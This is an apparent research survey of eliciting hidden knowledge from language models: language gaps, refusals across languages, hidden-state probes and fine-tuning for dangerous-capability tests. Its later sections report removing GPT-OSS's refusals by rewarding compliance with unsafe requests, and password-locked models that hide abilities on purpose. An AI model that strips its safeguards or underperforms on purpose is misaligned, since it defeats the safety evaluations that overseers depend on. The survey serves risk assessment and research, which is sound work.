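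The researchers tested 16 languages. The gaps were especially large in languages with less training text, such as Finnish, Bengali and Amharic. Weak command of the language is a more plausible explanation for these gaps than for those in French or German.

The researchers relabelled the options and reminded the models in the prompt that several languages might appear, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. Worked examples that asked for an English translation first did not help either, partly because some models kept writing and never chose an option.

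Five ordinary worked examples did raise scores. On the mixed-language exam, GPT-4 reached 73.58% with English examples and 77.71% with mixed-language ones. The higher score is about 4 points below GPT-4's 81.82% on the English exam, but the two aren't directly comparable because the English score was measured without examples. The Llama 3 8B scores in the table show why this matters. They were measured with English examples on the English exam and mixed-language examples on the mixed exam.

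| Llama 3 8B | English exam (%) | Mixed exam (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60.54 | 48.62 | 11.92 |
| Five examples | 65.00 | 51.65 | 13.35 |
| English fine-tuning, five examples | 64.97 | 50.88 | 14.09 |
| Mixed-language fine-tuning, five examples | 64.91 | 54.64 | 10.27 |

The examples helped more on the English exam than on the mixed-language one, so the gap widened. Chua and colleagues narrowed the gap by fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that they had cut into short pieces, each translated into a randomly chosen language. This raised accuracy on the mixed-language exam by about 3 points, whereas fine-tuning on the same articles in English lowered it slightly.

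Both versions had the same content, so new facts are unlikely to explain the difference. Mixed-language fine-tuning on a smaller set of articles also improved scores on a Harry Potter quiz, even in languages not used in the training. A keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in those articles. The method therefore seems to have made existing knowledge easier to use, although most of the gap remained.

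### Consistent mistakes or scatter

Piratla and colleagues examine how a model's wrong answers in a target language are distributed when it answers the same question many times. One ECLeKTic question, from a Hindi article, is when Kreeda Bharti was established, and the correct answer is 1992. If a model could not access the fact at all, its guesses might be almost any year. If it knew the fact with less certainty, they should scatter around 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years.

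In their statistical model, each possible answer k has a score z(k), and its probability is proportional to

exp(α × z(k))

The number α controls how much more likely the model is to give high-scoring answers than low-scoring ones. If two languages share the same scores but α is lower in one, errors in that language are scattered across different answers, and the researchers call them unbiased. If a different answer scores highest in that language, the errors are biased, and the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

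Scatter alone can produce a large gap. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and in Hindi the right one has a probability of 0.99 while the others share the rest equally. The right answer is then 9,801 times as probable as any other. If α is half as large in Hebrew, that ratio falls to its square root, 99. Because there are 99 wrong answers, the right one then has a probability of 0.5. The model would be almost always right in Hindi and wrong half the time in Hebrew, but a vote over several Hebrew answers would usually recover the right one. If a wrong answer had the highest probability, voting would select it more often.

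The researchers collected ten answers per question and language from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the average answer in the source language with the average in the target languages, using numerical representations of meaning to average free-text answers. The distance between the two averages shrank steadily as they combined more answers, as the scatter explanation predicts. With ten answers, they judged about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of mixed-language MMLU questions to be unbiased.

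Those percentages cover all questions, including the ones a model answers identically in both languages, so they do not show that scatter causes 90% or 95% of the errors. Suppose a model gives the same answer in both languages to 90 of 100 questions, and consistently gives a different, wrong answer in the target language to the other 10. The estimate would be 90%, even though scatter caused none of the errors that depend on language.

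Questions about years give more direct evidence, because the researchers could check the answers exactly. Combining ten answers raised accuracy in the target language, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant in three of four models. These questions make up only about 18% of ECLeKTic, so a small gap could have gone undetected.

At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave the wrong founding year, 1986, so lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeated sampling.

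The researchers also put five translations beside the original question and asked for a single answer. They left out translations in the source question's script to avoid giving that question away. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the rise in target-language accuracy divided by the original gap.

| Model | Source language, original | Target languages, original | Target languages, with translations | Share of gap recovered |
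|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 62.5 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek-R1 also improved in the source language, from 44.3% to 51.4%, so part of its gain did not come from closing a language gap. Translations also give the model several spellings of each name, which could help it recognise the name without reducing scatter. This experiment therefore supports the statistical account less directly than repeated sampling does.

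The method also did not help with every pair of languages. When the researchers asked questions from Hebrew and Indonesian articles in those languages, GPT-5's overall success fell from 46.6% to 31.0% with five translations, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 26.8% to 14.6%. These results come from a small part of the test, but they make it unsafe to assume that more translations always help.

### Separate stores for each language

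Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, favour a different explanation, that models often store facts separately for each language. They asked 14 models which country various people, places and festivals belong to, using about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the language associated with the correct country and 9.9% of the time in other languages. Llama-3-8B was wrong 4.6% and 25.8% of the time, respectively.

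But the language of these questions can suggest the answer. A model that has never heard of the artist Rashed Al Shashai may guess Saudi Arabia if the question is in Arabic, but it has no such clue in Swahili. Some of the apparent knowledge in the associated language may therefore be guessing. The results also depend on script. Error patterns were similar for Hindi and Nepali, and for Russian and Ukrainian, which would be surprising if each language's facts were stored separately, with no access from other languages.

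*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) offers better control over what a model has read. The researchers further trained a model on Persian text with all mention of the people and things in the test removed, then asked it in Persian about facts it had seen in English. It scored 39.9%, compared with 26.0% expected without transfer, which means some knowledge had transferred between the languages but most had not.

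That result is hard to explain by scatter alone or by completely separate stores. It comes from one pair of languages, and the larger models in Piratla and colleagues' study may share more knowledge between languages. The two accounts can also apply to different facts in the same model.

Asking in several languages does not teach the model the answers, but it may be useful under either account. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that combining answers from different languages improved ECLeKTic accuracy more efficiently than spending extra computation in the question's own language. The model might recall facts in the other languages that it cannot recall in the original one, or its answers in those languages might simply vary less.

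### Refusals in six languages

A model may also refuse a question in one language and answer it in another. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, except those a model did not support. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals and another 8.8% did not match the person in question.

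The language with the most refusals differed between models:

- The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish.
- Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic.
- Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.
- Most other models had similar rates in every language.

The language and the subject of a question had separate effects on refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about other figures, in line with their concealment of political facts, but they refused most often in Arabic. A test only in Chinese would have missed the Arabic refusals.

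Some refusals may come from separate filters rather than the model's weights. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of text, and GigaChat and YandexGPT repeated stock replies, which suggests that filters had blocked the question or the answer. Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters than with the optional ones turned off. Other replies stated that the model did not know the person. Noels and colleagues counted some of these as refusals, although the model may have lacked the information.

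Training text could also contribute. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese. Simplified text comes largely from mainland China, where censorship affects what people publish.

These figures concern political biographies. Refusals of dangerous requests may follow a different pattern, because safety training targets them directly.

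### What a translated test measures

A model can score lower on a translated test both because it recalls fewer facts and because it refuses more questions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model refuses 5% of questions in English and gets 70% of the rest right, for a score of 66.5%. In Swahili it refuses 20% and gets 60% of the rest right, for a score of 48%. If it had refused only 5% in Swahili, it would have scored 57%. About half of the 18.5-point drop therefore comes from refusals, but a tester who saw only the two scores could mistake all of it for missing knowledge.

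The refusal rate can be misleading too. If the model misunderstands a question that it would have refused in English, it may reply with something irrelevant or invented. Its refusal rate then falls, though it is no more willing to answer the original question. The rate can also rise when the model is no less willing to answer, either because a translation makes a harmless question sound harmful or because a tester counts "I don't know this person" as a refusal.

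Detecting refusals adds another source of error. A list of English key phrases misses many refusals in English and will miss nearly all of those in Arabic. A judge model can read other languages, but Piratla and colleagues found that theirs made slightly more mistakes outside English. Faulty translation also causes some apparent language gaps. In one ECLeKTic question, the festival "Rock Basement" was mistranslated into Chinese as "Rock Cellar", and the wrong answers disappeared when the researchers restored the name.

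## Correct answers found in probabilities and hidden states but rarely sampled

A model may never write the right answer, even when the question is reworded or translated. A tester with access to the weights can still look for that answer in the probabilities the model gives to possible answers and in its hidden states, the activations it computes as it processes those answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked in both places in *Inside-Out* and found that small models often rank correct answers above wrong ones without being able to produce them. The gap in ranking was large, but it yielded only a few extra correct answers.

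### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues start with a list of candidate answers to a question, some correct and some incorrect, and a scorer that gives each candidate a number. They pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A tie does not count as a win. Scores assigned at random would give an average K of about 0.5. A second measure, K\*, equals 1 when K is 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of questions with a perfect ranking.

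The study compares four scorers:

- Answer probability multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is the chance that the model writes exactly that answer.
- Length-normalised probability takes the geometric mean of the same token probabilities, which corrects for length.
- Verification probability, or P(True), comes from showing the model the question with one candidate and asking whether the candidate is correct. The score is the probability of the "correct" option relative to the "incorrect" one.
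- The probe is a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state after the question and the candidate, and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.

The first three scorers are external because they use only the model's output probabilities, while the probe is internal. By the study's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal scorer has a significantly higher average K, in the statistical sense, than every external scorer.

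One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how each method scored Gemma-2-9B's six candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
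| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By answer probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. Normalising for length lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. With verification, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K\* is 1.

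The probe's advantage was entirely in how it ranked the six candidates. Its highest score was only 0.465, so a yes-or-no threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all of them.

The example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The question contains the word "Volvo", so a scorer could favour both correct answers without any stored fact about buses. A random ordering of the six candidates would also put both correct answers on top one time in 15.

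### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

The full study used three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these types of question because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, compared each answer with the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%, although about 9% of the manufacturer answers it accepted were wrong. On average, the samples did not include the reference answer for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it to the candidates. For 56% of questions,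 all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external scorer in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%. Verification probability was the best external scorer every time. Llama's gap was small because of this scorer, as the other two fell much further behind the probe.

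For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model practically never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question only if none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. The true probabilities were probably much lower than 0.01, because an answer with a probability of 0.003 would appear at least once in about 95% of sets of 1,000 samples.

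Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. On average, a model gave over 200 different answers to each spouse question, and a random ranking would seldom put the one correct answer first in a list that long. A random ranking would succeed more often on questions with few candidate answers.

### From ranking to usable accuracy

Because a user needs one answer rather than a ranking, Gekhman and colleagues used several methods to choose one from the 1,000 samples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

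| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

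Choosing answers with the probe scored 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding, but it required sampling and scoring 1,000 answers per question. The gain was only 1 point for Gemma, which had the largest gap in ranking, and 3.3 points for Llama, which had the smallest.

This mismatch can occur because K counts every pair, while accuracy depends only on the top candidate. If two of 200 wrong answers outscore the one correct answer, K is 0.99 but the chosen answer is wrong.

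The 32.0% shows how often the probe would pick the correct answer if something else supplied it. No one could obtain this score in practice, because the tester has to know the correct answer to put it on the list. The 44.3% is even less realistic because it requires a perfect judge. It also includes correct answers that the model may have hit by luck in 1,000 attempts.

### Why answer probabilities recovered little

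Choosing the sample with the highest answer probability gained only 1.1 points, because greedy decoding already follows the same probabilities. The two methods differ when the most probable first token does not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model assigns the first name "John" a probability of 0.40 and "Mary" 0.35. If four surnames are equally likely after "John", each full name has a probability of 0.10. If "Smith" has a probability of 0.9 after "Mary", "Mary Smith" has a probability of 0.315. Greedy decoding starts with "John" and misses this more probable answer, while scoring whole answers selects it.

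That correction cannot help when the model gives the whole correct answer a tiny probability. On the B58 question, "BMW" has the highest probability, 0.761, however the tester searches. Adding missing reference answers to the candidates never raised the average K\* under answer probability, and lowered it in 7 of the 12 combinations. In those cases the model had ranked the correct answer first, but in a different wording from the reference.

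Drawing more samples has the same weakness. On the author questions, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. A tester would need about 6,900 samples for an even chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 0.0001, and would then have to pick it out from a longer list of wrong answers.

In a later study, Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking can change the probabilities and bring up correct answers that ordinary sampling rarely or never produces. The relative gain was largest in the less capable models. The study did not use the models from *Inside-Out*, so it is unclear how much of the 7.2% those models would recover by thinking.

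Verification ranked answers better than answer probability did, which shows that output probabilities contain information that answer probability does not capture. The accuracy comparison did not include verification probability, so some of the probe's 2.5 points might have been available without hidden states.

### What else the probe could be reading

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, so in principle it could have learned facts as well as a general sign of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no training question's subject was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, since knowing whom one spouse married answers the question about the other. Training on half as many questions worked almost as well. Labels for other books seem unlikely to teach a linear classifier who wrote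 a particular one.

Another possibility is that a probe merely recognises easy questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that this inflated some earlier results. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for it by using hidden states recorded on the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, another model's states usually predicted this about as well as the model's own.

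Much of that similarity arose because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On the rest, a probe of the model's own states did slightly better than the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and perfect prediction. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

*Inside-Out* largely avoids confusing question difficulty with correctness because K compares only answers to the same question. A probe that detected only difficulty would give all of those answers the same score, so it would never rank a correct answer above an incorrect one.

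It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to how an answer looks. Each training pair consisted of a correct greedy answer and a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at temperature 2. The researchers used questions the model could answer so that the probe would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than known questions from unknown ones. But greedy answers are much more probable than answers sampled at temperature 2, so the probe could have learned to prefer probable answers. The 7.2% are evidence against this, since the probe ranked those answers first even though the model gave them very low probabilities.

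Wording is a more serious concern. The researchers kept a greedy answer for training only if it matched the reference, so every correct example was worded like a reference answer, while answers sampled at high temperature can be untidy. The reference answers they added to the test are worded just as tidily, so a probe that had partly learned this difference would rank them too high. Training a second probe on the candidates without the questions would show how much the wording contributes.

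Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested models that wrote conclusions to logic problems in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They found that ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes of the hidden states.

In a second experiment, the task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 0.96 with the premises included and 0.82 with the conclusion alone. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion was on its own.

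The same model answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

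Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That conclusion applies less directly to *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards "yes" raises every candidate's verification score without changing their order, so it cannot explain a gap in K. The logic problems also tested reasoning from given premises rather than recall of facts.

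### A link to the subject is not the whole fact

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is wrong, but it is drawing on a real association, because he lived there. A model that has learned nothing about a person may guess a city.

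The researchers separated errors based on a real association from unassociated guesses by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated guesses and between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors based on a real association, where 0.5 is chance.

This suggests a weaker reading of the 7.2%. If the wrong candidates for an obscure author are mostly guesses, the correct name may rank first because it is the only one with any link to the book. That link would still be knowledge stored in the weights, but the probe might rank an illustrator or a translator just as high. Sampling the wrong answers from the model reduces this problem somewhat, since they include plausible answers linked to the subject. In the B58 example, the probe ranked "BMW" below both correct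 answers despite its link to the engine.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for truthfulness generally fail on new kinds of tasks but transfer between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, so factual questions seem to share some internal signal. Transfer alone cannot show whether that signal represents truth or a link to the subject.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

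Even a perfect ranking shows only that a model can recognize the correct answer, because the tester supplies the candidates. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tracked recognition and production separately while fine-tuning eight open models on 150 invented facts, which appeared in training only as plain statements. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. During that gap, some models verified facts well above chance while producing almost none.

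When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the model's ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while its ability to verify them declined more slowly. After fine-tuning, the model in *Knowing but Not Saying* stopped producing many trivia answers it had previously recalled, but it still ranked the first token of the correct answer near the top of its predictions.

Models can also accept too many answers as correct when verifying them. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A model's agreement with a correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows it unless the model also rejects plausible alternatives, as K requires.

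Most of the gap disappears when the answer options are listed together. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the correct option from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On five knowledge tests, including three parts of MMLU, the probes' scores ranged from 0.6 points below to 3.4 points above the models' own. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probes scored about 20 points higher than the models.

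The small gains on knowledge tests suggest that a model uses most of what a linear probe can find when it sees all the answer options together. P(True) shows the model one candidate at a time, which may be why "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" could both score 0.980. The questions in *Inside-Out* were also harder, so the format alone may not explain the difference between the two studies.

Park and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA may be an exception because models tend to choose confident answers over cautious ones. But a probe trained on the test's own questions could also learn that cautious options tend to be correct on that test.

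### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters because generating, judging and scoring up to 1,000 answers for each question takes a lot of compute. Studies of larger models measure the gap in other ways.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 family of models because its training data is public, which let them count how often a person or thing appeared in that data. They wrote four-option questions about entities that appeared only once. The table gives accuracy and probe scores in percent.

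| Model size | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | Probe score, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6 | 63.3 | 84.3 |
| 13 billion | 60.9 | 64.3 | 82.2 |
| 32 billion | 68.2 | 67.7 | 84.3 |

The difference between the probe score and accuracy without examples fell from about 31 points to 16, but the two measures are on different scales. Accuracy measures how often the model chose the right option, while the probe score measures how well hidden states separate the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A probe can detect a wrong answer without any information about the right one. Ye and colleagues therefore rely on how each measure ranks the test conditions, and they also find that the gap narrows with size on that basis.

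The accuracy columns can be compared directly. Five worked examples raised the smallest model's accuracy by nearly 10 points but did not improve the largest model's, so ordinary prompting recovered some of the smallest model's missing performance.

Ashuach and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3-32B. Where models disagreed, Qwen3-32B's own hidden states again had a small advantage on two of the three factual data sets. This is evidence of a model-specific signal at that size, but it does not show that the model ranks correct answers it cannot produce.

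For frontier models, the evidence comes only from their answers. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older or less widely reported events, the models often could not produce the fact but verified it better than chance. For recent, widely reported events they could do both, though they remained worse at producing lottery numbers than at verifying them. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models fail to recall many Wikipedia facts they have encoded. Outside researchers cannot read these models' hidden states, so they cannot test whether a probe would find correct answers that verification misses.

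## Fine-tuning as an upper bound in dangerous-capability assessments

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to judge whether it knows enough to help someone build a biological weapon. AI companies' safety policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both rely on tests of such capabilities. A low default score on these tests is weak evidence of safety, because refusals, unlearning or a poor prompt can hide knowledge that someone later brings out. Some assessors therefore fine-tune the model and test it again before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

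The case for fine-tuning in these assessments is strongest when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer cannot take it back. Refusals also protect open models poorly. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the best open-weight model refused less than half of the prompts about dangerous biology. Closed models carry some of the same risk because their weights may leak, some providers let customers fine-tune them, and users may find prompts that the assessors never tried.

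### Lower bounds and upper estimates

Assessors sometimes describe a fine-tuned score as an upper bound on what a model can do. Strictly, it is a lower bound. If s(e) is the model's score under elicitation method e, its full ability is the highest score that any method could reach:

C = maximum of s(e) over all possible methods

Nobody can try every method, so the score from any one of them is at most C, apart from random error. The same score can still be an upper estimate for a particular group of people, whose best result is

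C(group) = maximum of s(e) over the methods that group could use

If the assessor's method works at least as well as anything the group could manage, the assessor's score is at least C(group).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 35% by default, 50% with the best prompts and 62% after the assessor fine-tunes it, and that an untried method would reach 70%. The fine-tuned score is a cautious estimate for someone who can only write prompts, because it is 12 points too high, but it is 8 points too low for a well-funded laboratory that finds the untried method.

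CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly frames dangerous-capability tests by what a model enables a particular actor to do. This framing explains how one document can refer to both upper and lower bounds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its biology tests as measuring "upper-bound capabilities", but warns that its cybersecurity results are probably "lower bounds". The upper estimate depends on a judgement about what attackers can do, and it becomes less reliable as better methods spread.

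### OpenAI's worst-case test of GPT-OSS

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Developers of other recent open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, a measure that does not show what a modified version could do.

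The researchers used reinforcement learning and first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and could preserve its scores on general tests. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. They published only a general account of the training and did not release the resulting models.

The main question was whether the model would reach what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human results on five tests.

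| Test | Format | Human score | Fine-tuned GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk | Written answers graded against a rubric | about 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
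| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short-answer questions on errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The released model scored about 0% on the long-form questions because it always refused them. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert score. Most of the other questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the released model rarely refused them.

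OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability. The model was strong on written biology questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed.

### What each change contributed

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Specialist training seems to have contributed less. The model lagged furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it still scored below them after training on material the team had created specifically for that skill.

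Of these changes, only removing refusals clearly revealed knowledge already in the weights. Gains from browsing are not evidence of hidden knowledge, because a fact the model finds on the web may not be in its weights. They still belong in a risk assessment, since an attacker can use the web too. The researchers blocked certain websites to keep the model from looking up the answers.

Taking the most common of several answers did not improve the model's score on the tacit-knowledge test. This matches the small gains from repeated sampling on ordinary factual questions.

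The cybersecurity results support the same interpretation. GPT-OSS never refused those tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. In 74% of attempts it did not try to browse, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Fine-tuning slightly raised its score on the hardest challenges, but within the margin of error. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

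GPT-OSS might also have lacked some knowledge, which fine-tuning could not bring out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from its pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. To estimate the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without this halving. The two models had similar biology scores, so the halving probably did little to limit what GPT-OSS knew.

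This comparison is weaker than the one between models that differ only in their training data, because o4-mini and GPT-OSS differ in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that training GPT-OSS on the documents filtered out of its training data might raise its scores further, but they did not try this. Their worst case therefore does not cover an attacker who trains the model on those documents.

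### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing GPT-OSS would add much to what people could already do with open models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On the long-form questions, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS was within the margin of error of all three. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. It was clearly ahead of the other models on TroubleshootingBench, but the original GPT-OSS was too, so fine-tuning does not explain that lead.

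The researchers did not fine-tune the comparison models or give them the same tools as GPT-OSS. They used special prompts and repeated attempts to get past refusals. The results therefore understate what the other models could do, and GPT-OSS's lead may have been smaller than it appeared, or nonexistent. This error makes the estimate of how much risk its release would add more cautious, but the results don't show how dangerous the other models would be after similar training.

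SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests with the researchers. On average, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS scored about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI reported that in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included long design tasks and manual testing, o3 was more reliable and gave deeper answers.

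Small differences between these models mean little. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned GPT-OSS one point ahead of o3, while o3 comes first in the model card. The researchers used a version from shortly before the release.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that GPT-OSS might add a little to open models' biological capabilities but would not advance them significantly. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing significant.

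OpenAI had asked outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. Among other changes, it added TroubleshootingBench because its questions are not available online. OpenAI declined to repeat all the tests with a procedure that selects the best of several attempts, since it expected little gain. That may be correct, but the procedure could only have made the estimate more cautious.

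### Models that hide an ability behind a password

An assessor who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement needs to know whether fine-tuning would have worked if the model had been hiding an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not.

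The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is the default. The researchers fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much ability returned. The original and suppressed scores come from the same model, which avoids a common difficulty with the recovery fraction.

For programming and mathematics, training on a single good worked answer was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and training on 512 was not much better than training on four. One worked answer cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an ability the model already had.

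Recovery was slower on MMLU, the closest of these tasks to factual recall. Restoring most of the score took a few hundred correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that an answer letter carries less information than a complete written solution and is easier to memorise. Even so, those few hundred answers could not have supplied the facts for the roughly 3,000 test questions.

Fine-tuning on one group of subjects usually unlocked the others as well, even when each group had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was much less effective, which matters to assessors who would rather train on harmless material than on hazardous questions. But in earlier unlearning experiments, training on ten general biology texts restored most of a model's score on hazardous biology, so how well harmless material works depends on how the knowledge was hidden.

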